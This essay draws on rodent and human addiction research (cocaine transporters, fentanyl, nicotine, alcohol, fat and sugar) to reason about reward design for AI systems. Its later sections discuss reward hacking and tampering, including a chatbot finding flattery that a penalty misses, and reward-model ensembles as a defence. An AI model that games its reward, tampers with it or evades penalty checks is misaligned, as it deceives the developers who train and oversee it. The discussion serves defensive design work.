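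Cocaine may not be the fairest test. It slows the removal of released dopamine and makes dopamine neurons fire less. Nicotine makes them fire in bursts, which is closer to the signal in the model. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues therefore compared nicotine with food in 134 rats in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor* (2014). They measured learning by the share of a rat's lever presses made on the lever that switched on the second cue, where 0.5 means no preference. With food, the share was 0.69 when the second cue was the only useful one and 0.59 when the rats already had a reliable cue, which is the normal blocking effect. With nicotine, the corresponding shares were 0.55 and 0.57.

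Jaffe and colleagues concluded that nicotine resists blocking. But neither nicotine group reliably learned about the second cue, and an experiment can't show that a first cue failed to block learning if the rats learn little without that cue. The direct comparison of the food and nicotine results was also not statistically significant (p = 0.08). A more suggestive finding is that the rats that responded most to the first nicotine cue had a share of 0.74 for the second cue, compared with 0.50 for the rats that responded least, though the high-responding group contained only seven rats. No such difference appeared with food.

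Redish interprets the nicotine result as evidence that the model applies to the minority of animals that become addicted. Only a small proportion of rats that take drugs in the laboratory continue once the drawbacks become large enough. Other modelers changed the theory instead. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) adds a baseline for reward that rises with long-term drug use, and allows for blocking with cocaine. The model in *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* predicts blocking for drugs only after extensive training with the first cue, because some of the brain's slower learning processes are still adjusting after moderate training.

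Choice experiments also cast doubt on a simple runaway value for cocaine. When each successive dose requires more lever presses, rats will work harder for cocaine than for the sweetener saccharin. Yet Serge Ahmed's laboratory found that the same rats reliably chose saccharin when offered a choice between the two. A single value for cocaine can't produce both results. Redish suggests that the two tests engage different decision systems, one based on habit and the other on planning.

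The model is still a clear account of how an action could defeat a learning signal, but most of the animals tested do not behave as it predicts. A minority may do so, and that is worth testing in a much larger sample.

### Cocaine and the three transporters

One dose of cocaine raises dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline signals at once. Neurons release these chemicals into the gaps between cells, and proteins called transporters carry each one back into the neuron. Hnasko, Sotak and Palmiter (2007) note in *Cocaine-Conditioned Place Preference by Dopamine-Deficient Mice Is Mediated by Serotonin* that cocaine blocks all three transporters about equally well. Researchers have used genetically altered mice to find out which of the three signals make the drug rewarding.

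Most of these studies used conditioned place preference, which tests whether an animal has linked a place with something good. A mouse receives cocaine in one compartment and salt water in another, and researchers later measure where it spends its time. Other studies used self-administration, which tests whether an animal will work for the drug by having it press a lever or do something similar to get each dose.

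In 1998, two teams reported that cocaine was still rewarding for mice that lacked the gene for the dopamine transporter, which most researchers had considered cocaine's main target. One team tested self-administration and the other tested place preference. Mice that lacked only the serotonin transporter or only the noradrenaline transporter also developed a place preference for cocaine.

Researchers at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) then bred mice that lacked both the dopamine and the serotonin transporter. According to NIDA's *Study Clarifies Brain Mechanisms of Cocaine's High* (2001), these mice showed no preference for the place where they had received cocaine. Neither did mice with no dopamine transporter and only one copy of the serotonin transporter gene. But mice with one copy of the dopamine transporter gene and no serotonin transporter still preferred that place.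 This suggested that cocaine had two routes to reward, either of which was enough.

A third kind of mouse cast doubt on this. Chen and colleagues (2006) kept the dopamine transporter but altered it so that cocaine could not block it. *The Mechanistic Classification of Addictive Drugs* (Lüscher and Ungless, 2006) reports that cocaine neither raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of these mice nor produced a place preference. Cocaine could still block their serotonin transporters, so if that were enough for reward, the mice should have developed a preference. The drug even seemed to calm them. Ohio State University's *Genetically altered mice no longer like cocaine* reports that they covered about half as much ground after cocaine as after salt water, whereas normal mice ran all over the test box.

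| Mice | Can cocaine act on the dopamine transporter? | Can cocaine act on the serotonin transporter? | Place preference for cocaine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No serotonin transporter | Yes | No | Yes |
| No dopamine transporter | No | Yes | Yes |
| Neither transporter | No | No | No |
| Dopamine transporter insensitive to cocaine | No | Yes | No |

The self-administration results are less consistent. *Dramatically Decreased Cocaine Self-Administration in Dopamine But Not Serotonin Transporter Knock-Out Mice* (Thomsen et al., 2009) found that almost all mice without the dopamine transporter failed to self-administer cocaine reliably, contrary to the 1998 report. The same mice worked normally for food, so they could still learn the task. Lüscher and Ungless write that mice lacking both the dopamine and serotonin transporters stopped self-administering cocaine, but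 the NIDA experiment on those mice measured place preference instead.

### Why removing a channel can mislead

In two kinds of mice in the table, cocaine can act on the serotonin transporter but not on the dopamine transporter, yet it is rewarding only in the mice that have no dopamine transporter. The likely explanation is that these mice grow up with very high levels of dopamine, because nothing clears it away efficiently. Lüscher and Ungless explain that the serotonin transporter removes some dopamine only when levels are this high. Cocaine can then raise dopamine by blocking the serotonin transporter, which hardly happens in normal mice.

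Hnasko and colleagues discuss another possibility, that long exposure to high dopamine reverses serotonin's net effect on dopamine neurons, so that serotonin excites them. In support, they cite evidence that drugs that block only the serotonin transporter are rewarding for mice without a dopamine transporter.

In their own experiment, they found a similar change in mice whose dopamine neurons could not make dopamine. These mice need daily injections of L-dopa, which the body converts into dopamine, or they will not eat. The researchers gave them cocaine many hours after an injection, when their brains contained less than 1% of the normal amount of dopamine. The mice still developed a place preference at doses of 7.5 and 10 mg/kg. Fluoxetine, an antidepressant that blocks the serotonin transporter, also produced a preference in these mice but not in normal mice, which found higher doses aversive.

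Two further results suggest that normal mice rely on dopamine. A drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor removed the cocaine preference in normal mice but not in the dopamine-deficient ones, and a drug that quiets dopamine neurons removed it in both groups. Hnasko and colleagues infer that serotonin may still work through dopamine neurons in the deficient mice, with those neurons releasing some other chemical instead of dopamine. They caution that the second drug also acts elsewhere in the brain.

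They also object, reasonably, that Chen and colleagues tested only 5 and 20 mg/kg of cocaine. Neither dose produced a preference in the dopamine-deficient mice, but doses in between did, so Chen and colleagues might have missed a serotonin route in the mice with the insensitive transporter. The altered transporter also worked less well than a normal one, so those mice's brains might have adapted in a way that removed cocaine's effect.

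*Cocaine reward and locomotion stimulation in mice with reduced dopamine transporter expression* addresses the second concern. The mice had far fewer dopamine transporters than normal, all still sensitive to cocaine, and they developed a preference at both 5 and 20 mg/kg. A weak transporter alone therefore doesn't abolish the reward. The study doesn't settle the question about intermediate doses, because these mice still had transporters that cocaine could block.

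The dopamine transporter is probably the route that matters in normal animals, and the serotonin route is mostly a product of the missing gene. Antidepressants support this view. Millions of people take ones that block the serotonin transporter, and Lüscher and Ungless note that these drugs carry no risk of addiction. Cocaine's effect on serotonin may, however, restrain compulsive use.

Cocaine raises three signals at once, but they may not all add to the reward. The number of signals an action raises is only an upper limit on the number it exploits.

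### Cocaine with heroin

People who use drugs sometimes take cocaine and heroin together. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine by blocking the dopamine transporter. Heroin increases dopamine release without blocking the transporter. Lüscher and Ungless explain that opioids increase release by silencing neurons that normally inhibit dopamine neurons.

A simple calculation shows why heroin and cocaine together might raise dopamine by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the dopamine level equals the rate of release divided by the rate at which each unit is removed, and both rates start at 1. The level rises from 1 to 2 if heroin doubles the release rate, or if cocaine halves the removal rate. Together they raise it to 2/0.5 = 4, an increase of 3, whereas the separate increases add up to only 2. This calculation leaves out how real neurons regulate themselves, but the effects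 of two changes to different parts of one process often multiply.

*Self-Administered Heroin and Cocaine Combinations in the Rat* (Smith et al., 2006) compared heroin, cocaine and mixtures of the two. The mixtures raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens by more than the sum of the two drugs' separate effects. But their reinforcing effect was only additive, meaning a mixture was about as reinforcing as the strengths of its two ingredients would predict.

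The extra dopamine therefore did not make the mixture correspondingly more reinforcing. Reinforcement may level off when dopamine is already very high. Or part of heroin's appeal may not depend on dopamine, since mice without dopamine still develop a place preference for morphine, a closely related drug. Redish also describes experiments in which Berridge and Robinson filmed rats' facial expressions as they tasted something pleasant. Changing opioid signals altered these expressions. Changing dopamine signals altered how strongly the rats sought the reward, but not their expressions.

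This is a warning against using the size of an internal signal to judge the danger of a reward with several parts. The combination looked far worse than its ingredients by that measure, but no worse than expected when judged by the agent's behavior, which is the measure that matters.

### Fentanyl's two reasons to return

Cocaine and heroin both increase a signal that makes an action more attractive. Opioids such as heroin can also make stopping unpleasant. Psychologists call the first effect positive reinforcement and the second negative reinforcement, in which an animal repeats an action because it removes something bad. Older theories of addiction, such as the opponent-process theory of 1974, already combined the two. In that theory, a drug produces a strong pleasant state and then a strong unpleasant one, and with repeated use the pleasant state shrinks while the unpleasant one grows.

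In *Distinct µ-opioid ensembles trigger positive and negative fentanyl reinforcement*, Chaudun, Python and colleagues (2024) asked whether fentanyl's positive and negative reinforcement start from the same neurons. Fentanyl is a powerful opioid that acts mainly on µ-opioid receptors, which occur in many parts of the brain. The researchers gave mice fentanyl for five days, raising the dose from 0.06 to 0.30 mg/kg, and then injected naloxone, which blocks the receptors and triggers withdrawal at once. Dependent mice became immobile and made sudden jumps.

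Of the eight brain areas the team examined, only the central amygdala, a region involved in fear and pain, became significantly more active during withdrawal. The researchers then reduced the number of µ-opioid receptors in one area at a time. Doing so in the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons lie, cut the dopamine response to fentanyl by 66%. It also stopped mice from developing a preference for a place where they had received the drug, but did not prevent withdrawal. Reducing the receptors in the central amygdala greatly reduced the jumping during withdrawal.

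The separation is less complete than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, the dopamine response was abolished, but about a third of it remained. The abstract also describes the signs of withdrawal as eliminated, but the mice spent as much time immobile as before, so some part of withdrawal probably begins in another region.

More direct evidence comes from experiments in which mice could control the neurons with a laser. In one, pressing a lever triggered a laser that, like fentanyl, silenced the neurons that inhibit dopamine neurons. All nine mice learned to press, and they settled at about three laser pulses a minute. In another, the laser continuously stimulated the neurons in the central amygdala that carry µ-opioid receptors, and mice learned to press the lever to pause it.

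Fentanyl reduced both kinds of pressing, as it should if the drug already supplied what the lever offered. It took about 0.19 mg/kg to halve the pressing for reward, but only 0.07 mg/kg to halve the pressing for relief. (Fentanyl also changed how much the mice moved, so some of the reduction may have another cause.)

An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that a dose is worth 1 to an animal that has never taken the drug and going without is worth 0, so the advantage of taking the drug is 1. Now suppose that taking the drug makes the animal dependent, so that a dose is worth only 0.5 and going without is worth −2. The animal is now worse off whichever it chooses, but the advantage of taking the drug has risen to 2.5 because a dose avoids the penalty that earlier doses created.

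Fentanyl's effects build on each other over time, unlike a hack that fools two judges at the same moment, so a test of the first few doses would miss the second effect. Adding a penalty to a reward can also do harm. If the agent's own behavior can switch the penalty on and off, ending it becomes another way to earn reward.

### Fat and sugar

One action can raise two signals without a drug. The vagus nerve carries information about nutrients from the gut to the brain. In *Separate Gut-Brain Circuits for Fat and Sugar Reinforcement Combine to Promote Overeating*, McDougle and colleagues (2024) infused fat or sugar directly into the guts of mice and found that the two nutrients activate largely separate sets of vagal neurons. They labeled the neurons that responded to each nutrient so that they could remove or stimulate one set at a time. Removing a set stopped its nutrient from acting as a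 reward, and stimulating either set was enough to produce reinforcement.

Activating both pathways together released more dopamine in the striatum than activating either alone, and the mice ate more, even when the researchers kept the number of calories equal. A mouse that chooses the mixture gets more reward from each mouthful but no more energy, which is one of the things the reward signal helps an animal obtain.

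A mixture of fat and sugar can produce a larger total signal than the same calories of either alone, even if the two signals don't amplify each other, though they may. Suppose that each pathway has diminishing returns, so that its signal is the square root of the calories it detects, and that the brain adds the two signals. Then 100 calories of fat alone give √100 = 10, and so do 100 calories of sugar alone. Fifty calories of each give √50 + √50 = 14.1. The mixture gives a 41% larger signal for the same energy, even though both sensors are accurate.

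The same reasoning applies to any reward that limits how much each channel can contribute. Limits stop one channel from outweighing the rest, but they also favor an action that gets moderate reward from many channels over one that does a single thing well. This helps if the designer wants a balance, as with an owner who wants three clean rooms, but it is a problem if the easy way to get reward from many channels is not what anyone wants.

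Evidence from people is consistent with the mouse results. DiFeliceantonio and colleagues asked volunteers to bid for snacks high in fat, high in carbohydrate, or high in both (*Supra-Additive Effects of Combining Fat and Carbohydrate on Food Reward*, 2018). The volunteers bid more for the snacks high in both, even though all the snacks had similar calories and were liked about equally. Brain scans also showed a stronger response to these snacks in the striatum.

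The study measured bids for pictured snacks rather than overeating, and its brain scans measured blood flow rather than dopamine. It also can't show that the vagus nerve is responsible, since the volunteers already knew the foods. Still, it makes it less likely that the effect is limited to mice with tubes in their guts.

### Find where the channels meet

Addictive drugs act on the brain's reward system at many points. Lüscher and Ungless divide them into three groups. Opioids and cannabis act on receptors that quiet the neurons restraining dopamine cells. Nicotine and alcohol act on channels that let charged particles into or out of neurons. Cocaine and amphetamine interfere with transporters. All of these drugs raise dopamine in the same brain regions. LSD does not raise dopamine there, and animals will not work to get it.

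This convergence is strong but incomplete. Mice without dopamine can still find morphine rewarding, and Lüscher and Ungless say that addiction depends much less on dopamine once compulsive use has begun. The amygdala neurons behind fentanyl withdrawal send their main outputs to regions associated with aversion and pain. Their signal and the dopamine signal may combine only when the animal decides whether to take the drug again.

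A designer can ask the same two questions of any reward with several channels: do separate inputs feed one common output, and can one action reach them all? Extra channels give no protection at a common output, because an agent that can change the combined score does not need to fool any of the checks behind it. In Redish's model, the drug similarly acts on the error itself and leaves the animal's other predictions intact. Adding another check would not help, and the remedy is to prevent the agent from changing the combined score.

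Answering the second question requires testing channels in combination. Testing each channel separately would have shown that mice find fat rewarding and that they find sugar rewarding, but not that they overeat the mixture. A designer can fix the total effort or expense, as McDougle and colleagues fixed the calories, and compare behavior that aims at one channel with behavior that aims at two. It makes sense to start with pairs of channels that a single action could plausibly satisfy with little effort or expense.

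The mouse studies also suggest how to find out which channel a behavior exploits. The usual test is to remove one channel, retrain the agent and see whether the behavior disappears. But an agent trained without the channel may learn a habit it would never have acquired otherwise, much as mice without a dopamine transporter found cocaine rewarding through serotonin. A useful second test is to keep the channel but make it insensitive to the suspected behavior, as Chen and colleagues did when they made the transporter insensitive to cocaine. If an agent seems to earn a politeness reward by flattering its users, the designer can train another copy with a politeness reward that ignores flattery. Because the rest of the reward stays the same, any change in behavior is easier to trace to the flattery.

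## Check whether any channel acts as a brake: cocaine, nicotine and alcohol

Cocaine raises serotonin as well as dopamine, but the transporter experiments suggest that serotonin adds little to the drug's reward in normal mice. Its more important effect for a designer is that mice are less likely to keep taking cocaine despite bad consequences when the drug raises serotonin. An action that raises several channels can therefore be less compelling than one that raises a single channel, if one of the extra channels acts as a brake. Nicotine and alcohol also trigger brakes, and research on them shows several ways a brake can fail.

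### Cocaine and serotonin

About 20% of long-term cocaine users become addicted. In *Synaptic mechanism underlying serotonin modulation of transition to cocaine addiction*, Li, Simmler and colleagues (2021) asked whether serotonin helps protect the rest. They used mice whose serotonin transporter works normally except that cocaine cannot bind to it. These mice have normal serotonin levels, and a dose of cocaine raises their dopamine but not their serotonin. Chen and colleagues used the same method on the dopamine transporter.

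The mice learned to press a lever for infusions of cocaine, and the number of presses required for each infusion rose from one to three. In a separate session, each dose required more presses than the last, to measure how hard each mouse would work. In the four sessions that followed, every third infusion also brought a mild electric shock to the feet. A clustering algorithm used the lever presses and infusions from the last two of these sessions to separate the mice that had cut back sharply from those that had carried on.

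Three of 26 normal mice carried on despite the shocks, compared with 14 of 25 mice whose serotonin transporter could not bind cocaine. Other mice pressed a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons with a laser, a reward that lacks cocaine's effect on serotonin, and 60% of them carried on. When the researchers also gave citalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin by blocking its transporter, only 4 of 26 did.

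Serotonin seems to act on the connections from the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps evaluate outcomes, to the dorsal striatum, which helps control actions and habits. These connections were stronger in mice that carried on than in mice that gave up, whether the reward was cocaine or laser stimulation. The cortical neurons excite the striatum by releasing glutamate. In brain slices, serotonin reduced this release by acting on the neurons' 5-HT1B receptors. With less glutamate, the connection is less likely to strengthen, and the mouse is less likely to become compulsive.

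To test this account, the researchers removed the 5-HT1B receptor only from orbitofrontal neurons that connect to the dorsal striatum. Cocaine still raised serotonin in these mice, but those neurons could no longer respond to it. Of these mice, 57% carried on despite the shocks, compared with 13% of mice that kept the receptor.

| Reward | Mice that carried on, serotonin brake working | Mice that carried on, serotonin brake missing |
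|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | 3 of 26 (12%), normal mice | 14 of 25 (56%), cocaine cannot bind to the serotonin transporter |
| Laser stimulation of dopamine neurons | 4 of 26 (15%), given citalopram | 15 of 25 (60%), given salt water |
| Cocaine | 2 of 15 (13%), receptor intact | 8 of 14 (57%), receptor removed |

The groups are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 4% to 29% for the normal mice in the top row and from about 37% to 73% for the altered mice. But three experiments that manipulated serotonin in different ways gave nearly the same two percentages, which strengthens the evidence for the effect. The link through glutamate is less certain, because the researchers measured the strength of the connections only after the mice had become compulsive and did not observe serotonin preventing the change.

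In the University of Geneva's *How serotonin curbs cocaine addiction*, senior researcher Christian Lüscher describes serotonin as a natural brake that works four times out of five. About 80% of normal mice stop, but 44% of the altered mice stopped without the brake. The fair measure of the brake's effect is the fall from 56% to 12%. It prevented roughly 79% of the cases that would have occurred without it, which by coincidence is also about four-fifths.

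Serotonin did not make cocaine less attractive in general. Before the shocks began, mice with and without the serotonin brake took similar amounts of cocaine. How hard a mouse would work for a dose did not predict whether it would later accept shocks, and the two groups felt pain about equally. A designer who tested only how strongly the agent pursued reward would have concluded that the serotonin channel had no effect.

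Rats that lack the serotonin transporter behave differently. Caffino, Mottarlini and colleagues (2020), in *The role of the serotonin transporter in prefrontal cortex glutamatergic signaling*, gave rats access to cocaine for an hour a day over 15 days, without any punishment. Rats without the transporter took an average of 172 infusions, compared with 81 for normal rats. Each group had only six rats, and the researchers attribute part of the extra intake to anxiety, which is higher in animals that grow up without the transporter. The altered mice are better evidence about what serotonin does when an otherwise normal animal takes cocaine.

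### A brake that comes too late

The Geneva researchers also tested whether the brake could undo a compulsion. After the last shock session, they gave mice that had worked for laser stimulation a drug that activates 5-HT1B receptors before each session for three days. The drug did not change the mice's behavior. Li, Simmler and colleagues conclude that serotonin can prevent compulsion but cannot reverse it.

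The conclusion is broader than the test, which used one drug on one type of receptor for three days. *The neurochemical substrates of habitual and goal-directed control* cites earlier work in which lowering serotonin in the forebrain made rodents seek cocaine more compulsively. A drug that activates a different receptor, 5-HT2C, reversed the effect, as did an antidepressant of the same class as citalopram. Small trials of such antidepressants in people addicted to cocaine have given mixed results. It seems safer to conclude that this brake works by stopping a habit from forming, so it does little once the habit exists.

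An AI developer who notices a hack late in training and then adds a penalty could face a similar problem, although a large enough penalty will usually change the model's behavior if training continues long enough. Adding the penalty before training starts is easier, because the model never has to unlearn the hack.

### Nicotine and the habenula

Nicotine's brake acts on the reward more directly. The drug activates receptors for acetylcholine, one of the brain's own chemical messengers. Some of these receptors are on dopamine neurons, and activating them is rewarding. Others are in a pathway from the medial habenula to the interpeduncular nucleus, two small structures deep in the brain, and strong activity there makes animals avoid whatever caused it. The same dose can be both rewarding and aversive. *Neurobiological Mechanisms of Nicotine Reward and Aversion* (Wills, Ables and colleagues,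 2022) describes monkeys that pressed a lever for nicotine but also worked to avoid the same doses when someone else controlled the delivery.

As the dose in each infusion rises, animals first press more often for nicotine and then less often. *Habenular α5 nicotinic receptor subunit signalling controls nicotine intake* (Fowler, Lu and colleagues, 2011) studied mice that lacked α5, a protein subunit of some nicotine receptors. Normal mice adjusted their pressing to take about 1.5 mg/kg per session even when each infusion was stronger. This gives them about as much nicotine in the blood as a person has after five hours of smoking. Mice without α5 took more and more nicotine as the infusions became stronger.

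Using a virus to restore α5 in the medial habenula returned the mice to normal nicotine intake. Reducing α5 in the same place in rats made them take far more nicotine at high doses. Numbing the interpeduncular nucleus with a local anesthetic increased nicotine intake in normal rats, while numbing the region that contains the dopamine neurons reduced it.

A high dose of nicotine dampens the brain's reward system itself. Satiation alone would not readily explain this effect, though it could explain why animals take fewer strong infusions. Fowler and colleagues measured the weakest electric current to the reward system that a rat would work for. A low dose of nicotine lowered this threshold, whether or not the rats had normal α5 in the habenula. At 1 to 1.5 mg/kg, nicotine raised the threshold in normal rats but still lowered it in rats with reduced α5.

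Removing α5 from the whole animal makes the results somewhat harder to interpret, because it weakens both the reward and the brake. *Nicotinic Receptors in the Medial Habenula to Interpeduncular Nucleus Pathway* (Ciscato, Chouvaeff and Mourot, 2025) notes that some dopamine neurons also use α5 and do not respond to low concentrations of nicotine without it. The experiments that changed α5 only in the habenula are therefore more informative, and they support the same conclusion.

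Many people carry a variant of the α5 gene, called D398N, that makes the receptor work less well. According to Ciscato and colleagues, the variant is associated with weaker unpleasant reactions to nicotine and a greater chance of going from light to heavy smoking. Rats with the same variant also take more nicotine at high doses. *Comparative Assessment of Outcomes in Drug Treatment for Smoking Cessation* cites a meta-analysis of 24 studies of people with European ancestry, which found that smokers with two copies of the variant quit at a median age about four years later than those with none. Among those who developed lung cancer, smokers with two copies were diagnosed about four years earlier. The human findings are correlations, but together with the rodent experiments they make a strong case that a weak brake leads to heavier smoking.

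A later paper, *Nicotine aversion is mediated by GABAergic interpeduncular nucleus inputs to laterodorsal tegmentum* (Wolfman, Gill and colleagues, 2018), traced how the brake reaches the reward system. It found that the interpeduncular nucleus inhibits neurons in the laterodorsal tegmentum, a brainstem region that excites dopamine neurons. Normal mice learned to avoid a place where they had received 1.5 mg/kg of nicotine, but mice did not if the researchers used light to suppress this connection while the drug was acting.

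Wolfman and colleagues, like Fowler and colleagues, thought that only high doses engaged the brake. Jehl, Ciscato and colleagues (2025) found in *The interpeduncular nucleus blunts the rewarding effect of nicotine* that low doses engage it too. They blocked one type of nicotine receptor in the interpeduncular nucleus of mice, which reduced the nucleus's response to nicotine by 80%, according to The Transmitter's *‘Understudied secret’ in brain dampens nicotine drive in mice*. Dopamine neurons then responded more strongly to nicotine, and the mice came to prefer a place where they had received doses normally too low to be rewarding. The brake therefore seems to reduce the reward at every dose, not only above a threshold.

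### How the nicotine brake wears out

If such a brake exists, it may seem odd that nicotine is so addictive. Part of the answer is that the brake varies between individuals and weakens with use. Ciscato and colleagues describe genetically identical mice of which about half avoided high concentrations of nicotine and half kept consuming them. The mice that consumed more had weaker responses to nicotine in the interpeduncular nucleus. *Prolonged nicotine exposure reduces aversion to the drug in mice* (2023) reports that long exposure to the drug weakens this response, so an animal that starts to take more nicotine also loses some of the aversion that would have held it back. (Some studies of brain slices have found stronger responses after long exposure, perhaps because the receptors recover once the nicotine has gone.)

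The pathway also becomes active during nicotine withdrawal. *Why nicotine withdrawal feels so awful and what drives it*, from Technology Networks, describes University of Chicago experiments in which switching off a circuit involving the interpeduncular nucleus reduced withdrawal symptoms in mice. A structure that discourages the first cigarettes can therefore later discourage quitting, much as fentanyl withdrawal gives an animal a reason to take another dose.

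### Alcohol, a gene and a tablet

Alcohol's brake lies outside the brain's reward system. The liver converts alcohol into acetaldehyde, which is toxic, and the enzyme ALDH2 then converts that into harmless acetate. ALDH2\*2, a gene variant common in East Asia, makes the enzyme much less active. When carriers drink, acetaldehyde builds up and causes flushing, nausea and a racing heart.

In pooled case-control studies, mostly in Asian populations, carriers' odds of alcohol dependence were roughly a fifth to a quarter of other people's. Dependence is especially rare in people with two copies. Some carriers with one copy drink heavily despite the unpleasant reaction, and they face a higher risk of esophageal cancer because acetaldehyde damages DNA.

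Disulfiram, a drug for alcohol dependence, blocks the same enzyme and produces much the same reaction. Its effect lasts for days after the last dose, so a patient cannot safely drink on impulse, but one who plans ahead can stop taking the tablets, wait and then drink. Disulfiram tends to work better when someone watches the patient take it.

ALDH2\*2 and disulfiram differ in timing as well as in who controls them. The gene variant is present from the first drink, while doctors prescribe disulfiram to people who are already dependent, so we can't attribute the whole difference in their success to the patient's freedom to stop taking the tablets. The benefit of supervision is better evidence that this freedom matters, because supervision changes who controls the tablets but not the drug or the patient's history.

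### What made these brakes work

These brakes share three features when they work. First, the act that earns the reward also triggers the brake. One dose of cocaine raises both dopamine and serotonin, so a mouse cannot get the dopamine without the serotonin. Second, the brake discourages that act, whereas withdrawal penalizes its absence. Third, the agent cannot switch the brake off. A mouse cannot stop serotonin from reaching its orbitofrontal neurons, but a patient whose brake depends on a tablet can disable it by not taking the tablet.

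Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the details. Suppose that an agent can repeat an action up to 20 times and earns 1 each time, while a brake subtracts x²/10 for x repetitions. The total reward is

x − x²/10,

which is highest at x = 5, where the agent earns 2.5. The table shows what happens if the brake changes.

| Brake | Repetitions that earn the most | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full strength, x²/10 | 5 | 2.5 |
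| Half strength, x²/20 | 10 | 5 |
| Full strength, but never more than 5 | 20 | 15 |
| Switched off | 20 | 20 |

If the brake loses half its strength, as the nicotine brake might with long use, the agent repeats the action twice as many times. Limiting the penalty to 5 does much more damage. The limited brake is identical to the original up to seven repetitions, so a test within that range would not reveal the problem. After that, the reward keeps growing while the penalty does not, and the agent does best by repeating the action as often as it can.

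Limiting each channel's value is a sensible protection against extreme errors, but the designer must ensure the brake can still grow faster than the reward it opposes. The simplest way is to limit the reward more tightly than the brake. A gate avoids the problem by withholding the reward.

The last row shows why a brake is weak if the agent can switch it off. Doing so raises the total from 2.5 to 20, so the agent comes out ahead unless the penalty is at least 17.5. The designer would have to put the brake where the agent cannot affect it, or make the penalty for disabling it larger than the most the agent could gain.

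### How far the comparison with AI holds

These lessons apply only partly to AI systems, because drugs alter the brain's reward machinery itself, whereas most AI reward hacks leave the reward calculation alone and produce an output that a flawed measure scores too highly. The drug experiments are a closer match for reward tampering, in which an agent changes how its own reward is calculated. Rich food is a better comparison for ordinary hacks.

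Evasion therefore matters more for AI. Suppose a developer rewards a chatbot for warmth and adds a brake that lowers the reward the more it flatters the user. The chatbot cannot turn the brake off, but it may find a form of flattery that the brake does not detect. Mice cannot change cocaine to avoid its brake, but chemists can. Li, Simmler and colleagues suggest that a new drug's danger may depend on how strongly it binds to the dopamine transporter compared with the serotonin transporter. A drug that binds mainly to the dopamine transporter would give the reward with little of the brake. Training an AI model likewise favors any behavior that earns the reward without triggering the brake.

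These brakes did not evolve to stop people from taking purified drugs. Cocaine happens to bind to the serotonin transporter, and Wolfman and colleagues note that the connection they studied clearly did not evolve to make nicotine unpleasant. That connection also contributes to anxiety, and the habenula pathway helps animals avoid harmful substances in general. We can therefore infer little from these brakes' failures about what a deliberate design could achieve. Their successes are not reassuring either, because they depend partly on luck, and a designer has no reason to expect a hack to trigger an unrelated penalty.

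A brake that works in most animals may also be too weak for a model in training. If 12% of mice become compulsive, their compulsion doesn't spread to the other 88%. But a model's attempts at a task all update the same network. If a hack gets past the brake in 12% of attempts and earns more reward than honest work, training will make it more common until it dominates. The brake should therefore be judged by how often the model hacks at the end of training.

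The usual penalty for moving too far from a model's original behavior has all three features of a good brake: it responds to the changes that training makes, it opposes them, and the model cannot switch it off. But Kwa and colleagues proved that it can miss rare, extreme outputs. A brake must also respond strongly to the behavior that earns the unwanted reward, even when that behavior is rare.

The mouse experiments also measure only a narrow part of addiction. Everitt (2014), in *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories*, accepts persistence despite punishment as a model of compulsion, but describes addiction as a longer process. Drug use begins as a deliberate choice, becomes a habit that familiar cues can trigger, and becomes compulsive in some individuals as the prefrontal cortex loses control over the habit. Cues can cause craving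 and relapse even long after a person has stopped. Everitt also distinguishes seeking a drug from taking it, because different brain circuits support them. The Geneva experiments punished only taking. Four sessions with mild shocks cannot show whether serotonin would protect a mouse from relapse months later.

A mouse that accepts a small shock for something it values highly isn't necessarily reward hacking, because it may be making a reasonable trade. To call its behavior a hack, a researcher would also need to show that it harms the animal's health or survival. A designer testing a brake likewise needs to measure both how often the agent repeats the behavior when it is penalized and how a held-out measure of the true reward changes. If the behavior becomes less frequent but the held-out measure doesn't improve, the agent has probably found another form of the behavior that the brake doesn't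 detect.

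## Test whether redundant judges make the same mistakes: ensembles of reward models

When an agent finds a form of flattery that one check misses, another check may still catch it. Developers of language models have tested this idea mostly with ensembles of reward models that all measure the same thing, usually how much people would like an answer. These ensembles reduce reward hacking, but by less than you might expect from the number of models, because the models often overrate the same bad answers.

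### How a reward model learns, and where it fails

To train a reward model, developers show people a prompt x with two responses and ask which is better. The model gives each response a score r, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

P(people prefer y₂ to y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

A response that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons between them, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

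A judge's predictions depend only on the difference between two responses' scores, so it could add 10 points to every response to a prompt without changing its predictions. In an ensemble, that judge would almost never give the lowest score, so taking the minimum would almost always discard its scores. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a training penalty that kept the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

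A reward model learns from people's comparisons of responses that ordinary models write. An agent trained against it moves toward whatever scores highest, including kinds of response that nobody compared, where the reward model is extrapolating. To see how much these extrapolations differ, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, with different random seeds. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human preferences, which gave 25 reward models. On new pairs of ordinary summaries, the largest version of these models agreed with people 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning then increased the disagreement.

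### When disagreement exposes a hack

Disagreement between judges can be useful because it marks the answers on which at least one judge must be wrong. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine reward models' scores: the mean, the minimum (which the paper calls the worst case), and the mean minus λ times the variance. A larger λ penalizes disagreement more.

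Suppose that three judges score three answers to one question, and that λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Off-topic answer that fools one judge | 4.0, 1.0, −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Padded answer that fools all three | 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |

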